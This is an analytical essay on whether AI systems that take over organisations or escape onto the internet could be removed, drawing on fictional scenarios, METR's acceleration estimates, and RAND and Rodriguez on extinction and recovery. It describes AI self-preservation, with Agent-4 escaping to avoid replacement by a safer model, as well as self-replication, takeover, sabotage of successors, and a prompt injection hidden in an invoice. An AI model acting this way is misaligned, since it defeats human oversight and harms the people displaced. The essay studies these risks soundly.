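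Limited AI might also seize something it can't run. A criminal with a stolen password can lock a hospital out of its records in an afternoon, but could not run its operating theatres. Suppose AI agents take over a water company, lock out its staff, and make 40 decisions a day about valves, chlorine and repairs. If they get 99% of them right, they will make 146 mistakes a year, without the staff who would have caught those mistakes. An agent earned nothing in METR's money-making test, which suggests that running an organisation would have been hard for the agents of early 2026.

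Bad management doesn't end by itself. The hypothetical benefits office got worse for five years but kept its software. Failure ends a displacement only if the people harmed can do something about it and someone else is ready to do the work. Both conditions are met when a water main bursts, because the whole town complains and the former engineers still live nearby. But someone wrongly refused benefits may have only the software to complain to.

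People can also exploit a system's weaknesses, as human experts did when they beat superhuman Go programs with a single trick. A manager locked out by an AI agent might get back in by hiding an instruction in an invoice that the agent has to read. If the company uses many copies of the same agent, the same invoice may work on all of them. But anyone who finds the trick can use it, and a criminal who sent such an invoice before the manager did would gain control of the company.

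### Lost skills and people who benefit

Even a weak AI system may stay in place if nobody else can do its job. Replacing it depends mostly on whether any experts remain, because experts can train others. Suppose a country needs 400 people to run its electricity grid by hand, and each controller can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others. The number of controllers would triple every year, so five who came back from retirement would become 405 in four years. A country with none would have to start from manuals, with nobody to check whether the newcomers had learned the job. It could borrow controllers from its neighbours, unless they had automated their grids as well.

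People may also keep a skill but lose the authority to use it. If the law accepts bridge safety certificates only from an approved AI system, an engineer who can inspect a bridge still can't open it to traffic. Parliament could change that law in a day, so the barrier is weak as long as parliament works and wants to remove it.

Society's willingness to act against AI systems depends partly on who benefits from them. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about AI systems that copy themselves across the internet, cloud companies that rent computers to the escaped systems oppose strict identity checks on customers. One provider, or perhaps a dishonest employee, discovers a powerful stolen model on its machines and sells access to it instead of reporting it, because the authorities would probably confiscate the computers without paying for them. A few million people campaign for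 AI rights, with help from several hundred thousand of the escaped systems.

Although this story is invented, the motives in it are common. A supplier that earns £20 million a year from an automated benefits system has good reason to spend millions defending it. If the system costs 200,000 claimants an average of £300 each, they lose £60 million in total, three times what the supplier earns in a year. But a loss of £300 is too small for any one of them to have enough reason to hire a lawyer.

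Other people can outvote, prosecute or buy out those who profit from an AI system. For example, a government that paid for confiscated computers would remove the cloud provider's reason to stay silent. If ministers and a supplier could switch the system off but prefer not to, then they are in control rather than the system. That is little comfort to the claimants, but they face the old problem of winning power back from other people, and courts and elections exist for that purpose.

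### An infestation that nobody finishes clearing

AI that escapes onto other people's computers may survive even if no one defends it, because finding the last copies would take too much effort. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 100,000 unsupervised systems are running by November 2026, and removing all of them would mean shutting down most data centres. Governments target the most harmful systems and tolerate the rest. The population grows by roughly 58% a month to about a million by April 2027. Growth then slows, with 1.7 million systems running by mid-2027.

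Nobody has reported anything like that first 100,000, but the economic reasoning doesn't depend on the date. Suppose each copy does £500 of damage a year and would run for five years if left alone, so removing it saves £2,500.

| Copies | Cost of removing each one | Saving from removing each one |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 that are easy to find | £50 | £2,500 |
| 9,000 that hide among ordinary programs | £2,000 | £2,500 |
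| 1,000 on machines that nobody monitors | £50,000 | £2,500 |

Clearing the last thousand copies would cost £50 million and prevent £2.5 million of damage, so a government that looked only at these figures would stop after clearing 99,000. But the remaining copies can multiply. If they doubled every two months, there would be 64,000 within a year, and the government would have to keep clearing them indefinitely.

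People already live with similar infestations, such as spam, rats and the Conficker worm. An infestation of this kind fails the first test of reversal because nobody can stop it completely. But people can repair most of the damage and still make all the decisions they made before, so it persists without displacing them.

The greater danger is that the surviving copies could switch to a better model. In the timeline, someone leaks a model called Agent-2, which quickly replaces most of the weaker systems already running.

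### Holding on until stronger AI arrives

Limited AI might not need to keep control for long to displace humans permanently. A far more capable system could arrive within a few years and take over what limited AI had gained.

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly strong models. The AI systems that escape early in this branch never govern anything. They can give an existing model extra training or better tools, but they can't build a stronger one.

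The outcome is different when Agent-4, OpenBrain's most advanced model, escapes. It does so in October 2027, after realising that the company plans to replace it with a safer model. It spreads and begins work on a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by building a superintelligence of their own and introducing secure chips that escaped systems can't use. Agent-5 and the two countries could destroy each other, so Agent-5 negotiates a treaty that gives it territory in space, which is more lasting than anything over a million weaker systems had gained.

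Other stories about escaped AI divide the same way. In *AI and Leviathan*, weak agents leak onto the internet and spread like the Morris worm. Countries take control of computing and telecommunications. Shortages of data and computing power delay superintelligence, and the escaped agents remain one problem among many. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI called Clippy captures a billion devices, uses them to train itself into something much stronger, and eliminates humanity within a month.

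These endings differ because they make different assumptions about whether an escaped system can get enough computing power to train a stronger one. Suppose the training takes 10^27 operations, and each captured data-centre chip sustains 10^15 a second.

| Captured chips | Time to train a successor |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 116 days |

These times assume the chips work together perfectly, but captured machines in different places would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. A hundred thousand chips would also use about 100 megawatts, and their owners would presumably notice someone else using them. Limited AI therefore probably couldn't build its successor alone. Agent-4 could do so because it was already a brilliant AI researcher, which puts it at or beyond the upper edge of limited AI.

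AI companies are the more likely source of a stronger system, and they seem to be speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

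The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

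The pace affects the chance of reversal. Suppose a system that could make a displacement permanent is six years away at the old pace, and people have a 40% chance each year of taking the domain back.

| Pace of progress | Years until the stronger system | Chance that the displacement lasts until then |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 | 5% |
| 1.4 times as fast | 4.3 | 11% |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 22% |
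| Three times as fast | 2 | 36% |

The six years and the 40% are invented, and the table assumes that each pace stays constant. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace may change. More computing power and better methods both improve AI, so doubling overall progress through better methods alone requires researchers to find them two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power available for experiments does not change, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

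Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times per researcher, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of twelve times. If better models speed up researchers further, and those researchers then build still better models, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The square root also works against a runaway, because it means that each further doubling in the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report and calls her labour estimate very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but also that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on those might not carry over to running a power grid or outwitting the people who used to run it. Still, the estimate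 surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

The stepping-stone argument also needs a reason why a stronger system would side with the weaker one. The stronger system might have no interest in the weaker one, or its owners might use it to remove the weaker one. The weaker system's survival matters most if it can influence how people build its successor, as Hubinger's saboteur does, or if it has left people too dependent to refuse whatever comes next. In other cases, a dangerous superintelligence would be about as dangerous even if people had already taken back the benefits office. Faster progress makes the danger from superintelligence more urgent, but it doesn't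 make limited AI any harder to remove.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

AI could also do permanent damage without surviving it. At RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to describe exactly how AI might cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, who led the work and also studied last-resort shutdowns, says they began with the hypothesis that no scenario could be shown to lead to extinction. They asked only whether AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

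- **Nuclear war:** exploding all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. Even in the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.
- **Disease:** a germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but something would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
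- **Heating:** carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes of certain much stronger industrial gases would, if AI could arrange their manufacture without anyone noticing.

The team could not rule out extinction, but thought it would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident. An AI system would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the relevant weapons or factories, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed to kill the survivors.

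That last requirement is the dependence argument again, and it is much stronger against extinction than against AI control. An AI system that took control could keep its engineers alive, but one that killed everyone would have to replace them first, which limited AI can't do. However, the study covered only three familiar threats, and it deliberately counted only the death of every person as success. By that standard, a system that left a few million people alive in ruined countries would have failed.

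### Whether civilisation would recover

Survivors of a catastrophe might still die out later. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) considers catastrophes of any cause that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. Rodriguez judged extinction exceedingly unlikely in the mildest case and fairly unlikely in the worst, which leaves about 800,000 people. She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

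Rodriguez argues that, in the mildest case, food left in shops and warehouses would feed some survivors for one to ten years, long enough to learn to farm. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. But she also describes fit, well-equipped explorers who starved in places where local people thrived, such as the members of the Franklin expedition, who didn't know how the Inuit hunted in the Arctic.

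Her most striking argument is a calculation in which a catastrophe leaves 8 million people living in separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all of them die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Humanity is safest in many small groups, but only if, as Rodriguez stresses, what kills one group does not also kill the others. A drought would spare some groups, but an AI system that hunted survivors would threaten them all at once, so the reassuring figure in the first row would no longer apply. Limited AI probably couldn't keep hunting survivors for long without working power stations.

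People could survive a catastrophe without regaining a technological civilisation. In a draft that she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022, Rodriguez put the odds of regaining one at between 97% and 99.99%. She expected it to take between 100 and 3,700 years, or up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. The odds are high because she assumed that survivors would eventually recover unless they went extinct first, and she counted only the risk of natural extinction, at one in 870,000 a year.

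That assumption is open to doubt. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but the industrial revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about how much it depended on luck. When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She also said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

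She also thought recovery would be much harder once everyone who had run the old systems was dead. The country that ran out of grid controllers would have the same problem on a smaller scale. A society that had automated for a generation before its collapse might have almost no one with that experience even when the collapse began.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe The Future* (2022), is also fairly optimistic about recovery. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, with machines to copy and libraries to learn from. His main worry is that survivors might not have enough easily reached coal, which powered the first industrial revolution and which people have been burning ever since.

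In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield says he thinks extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he can't rule out either. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. For example, the survivors might rebuild factories and railways under a dictator whose family ruled for centuries. They would have repaired much of the damage, but most of them would not have regained a say in how they were governed.

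### A swarm, an administration and a war

A swarm of 100,000 AI agents running on household devices could send scams and steal computing power, and people might never stop it completely. But appliances wear out. If owners replaced a tenth of the remaining infected devices each year with ones the agents couldn't enter, about 35% would be left after ten years (0.9^10), without any other effort. Repairing the harm would mostly mean issuing refunds and changing passwords. Nobody would lose the power to decide anything unless some of the agents got into a system that a country depends on. To keep control of anything important, the swarm would need a much better model and time to use it.

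The automated benefits office is almost the reverse. Its manager could switch the software off immediately, but most claimants would then have to wait for their money, so the office has to let software it distrusts decide most claims until it has enough caseworkers. If the twelve remaining caseworkers can each train two others a year, and the newcomers do the same, there will be 108 after two years, nearly as many as before automation.

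That is tolerable with limited AI, which won't try to stop the staff training. The office can take back a tenth of the claims at first and more as people qualify, and it can reopen old cases if it kept the records. The plan fails if the ministry won't pay for 96 new staff, or if the last experienced caseworkers have left. Of the three cases, this one seems the most likely to last, although it needs the least capable AI and causes the least alarm.

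A war started by mistake would do the most damage and leave AI with the least control. RAND researchers have described six ways AI could cause a major war, but they think it probably won't. If a leader did start a war because of a false alarm from an AI warning system, switching off the system wouldn't stop it, because by then people would be fighting for their own reasons. A ceasefire could end the fighting but couldn't reverse the deaths. The warning system would probably fail along with the power grid, and the surviving governments would make their own decisions, with far fewer options.

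How much they could repair would depend on how much survived the war. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed about 90% of the city's buildings. Water pumps and a limited rail service were working within days, and the population returned to its earlier level in about a decade. But most of Japan was outside the blast, and workers and materials could come from elsewhere. After a nuclear war between large countries, many cities would need that help at once, and the places that could send it might be struggling to feed themselves.
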